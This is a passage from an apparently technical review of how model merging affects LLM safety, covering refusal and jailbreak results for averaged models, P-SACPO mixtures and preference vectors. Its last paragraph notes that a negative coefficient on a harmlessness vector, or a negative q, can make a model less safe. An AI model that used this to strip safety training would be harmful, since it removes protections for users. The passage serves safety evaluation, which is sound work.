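The two sets of parameter changes were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so the objectives did not move the parameters in opposite directions. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the poor results of averaging to a difference in size. The refusal model had trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its changes were four to five times as large in every layer. But when they retrained the refusal model on the same number of examples as the rating model, the model produced by simple averaging still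 rated only 10.5% of prompts correctly, and it refused only 58.8% of jailbreaks.

Averaging itself may have caused much of the loss, since it halves both sets of changes. Random guessing would get about 25% of the ratings right, so a merged model that scores 12.7% probably often gives no valid rating. Merging the rating model equally with the original Gemma would show how much of the skill remains when its changes are halved, but Choudhary and colleagues do not report that test. P-SACPO is less exposed to this problem because both of its models contain the helpfulness training. However, the merged model keeps only part of the change from safety training, and a skill that needs the full change could disappear at q = 0.5.

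Adding unrelated objectives can also reduce safety. Liang and colleagues first added their helpfulness and harmlessness vectors to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, then added vectors for supportive counseling and honesty. The harmlessness score fell from 3.59 to 2.67 but stayed well above the starting model's −2.27.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues that such losses have a limit. It examines merges between instruction-tuned models and their base models. As the base model's share rose, scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell to roughly the base model's level of 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper concludes that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model, and so adds no new risk when the base model is already public.

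The corresponding claim about P-SACPO is true for an ideal mixture, which is at least as safe on average as π_r because average safety never falls as qλ̄ rises. Averaging parameters doesn't guarantee this, and a merged model can have faults that are more severe than in either original model. The repetitive answers of the merged SACPO model in the RSA experiments may be an example. Being at least as safe as π_r is also a low standard, since helpfulness training can make a model more harmful than it was before.

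Each value of q therefore needs its own safety test, even if π_r and the safety-trained model both pass. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that a merged model's safety may vary with the capability involved, so developers should look beyond its overall score. An ideal mixture applies the same safety weight, qλ̄, to every prompt, but averaging parameters could have a stronger effect on some topics than on others. Separate results for several kinds of harm, and for harmless requests that sound dangerous, are more likely to reveal this than a single average.

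Releasing the separate parts of a merge creates a further risk, because anyone who has them can choose the ratio. Liang and colleagues found that a negative coefficient on the harmlessness vector makes a model more harmful, and they recommend safety validation and usage guidelines for any release of preference vectors. P-SACPO carries the same risk if a developer publishes both models, since setting q to zero recovers π_r and a negative q could produce an even less safe model.
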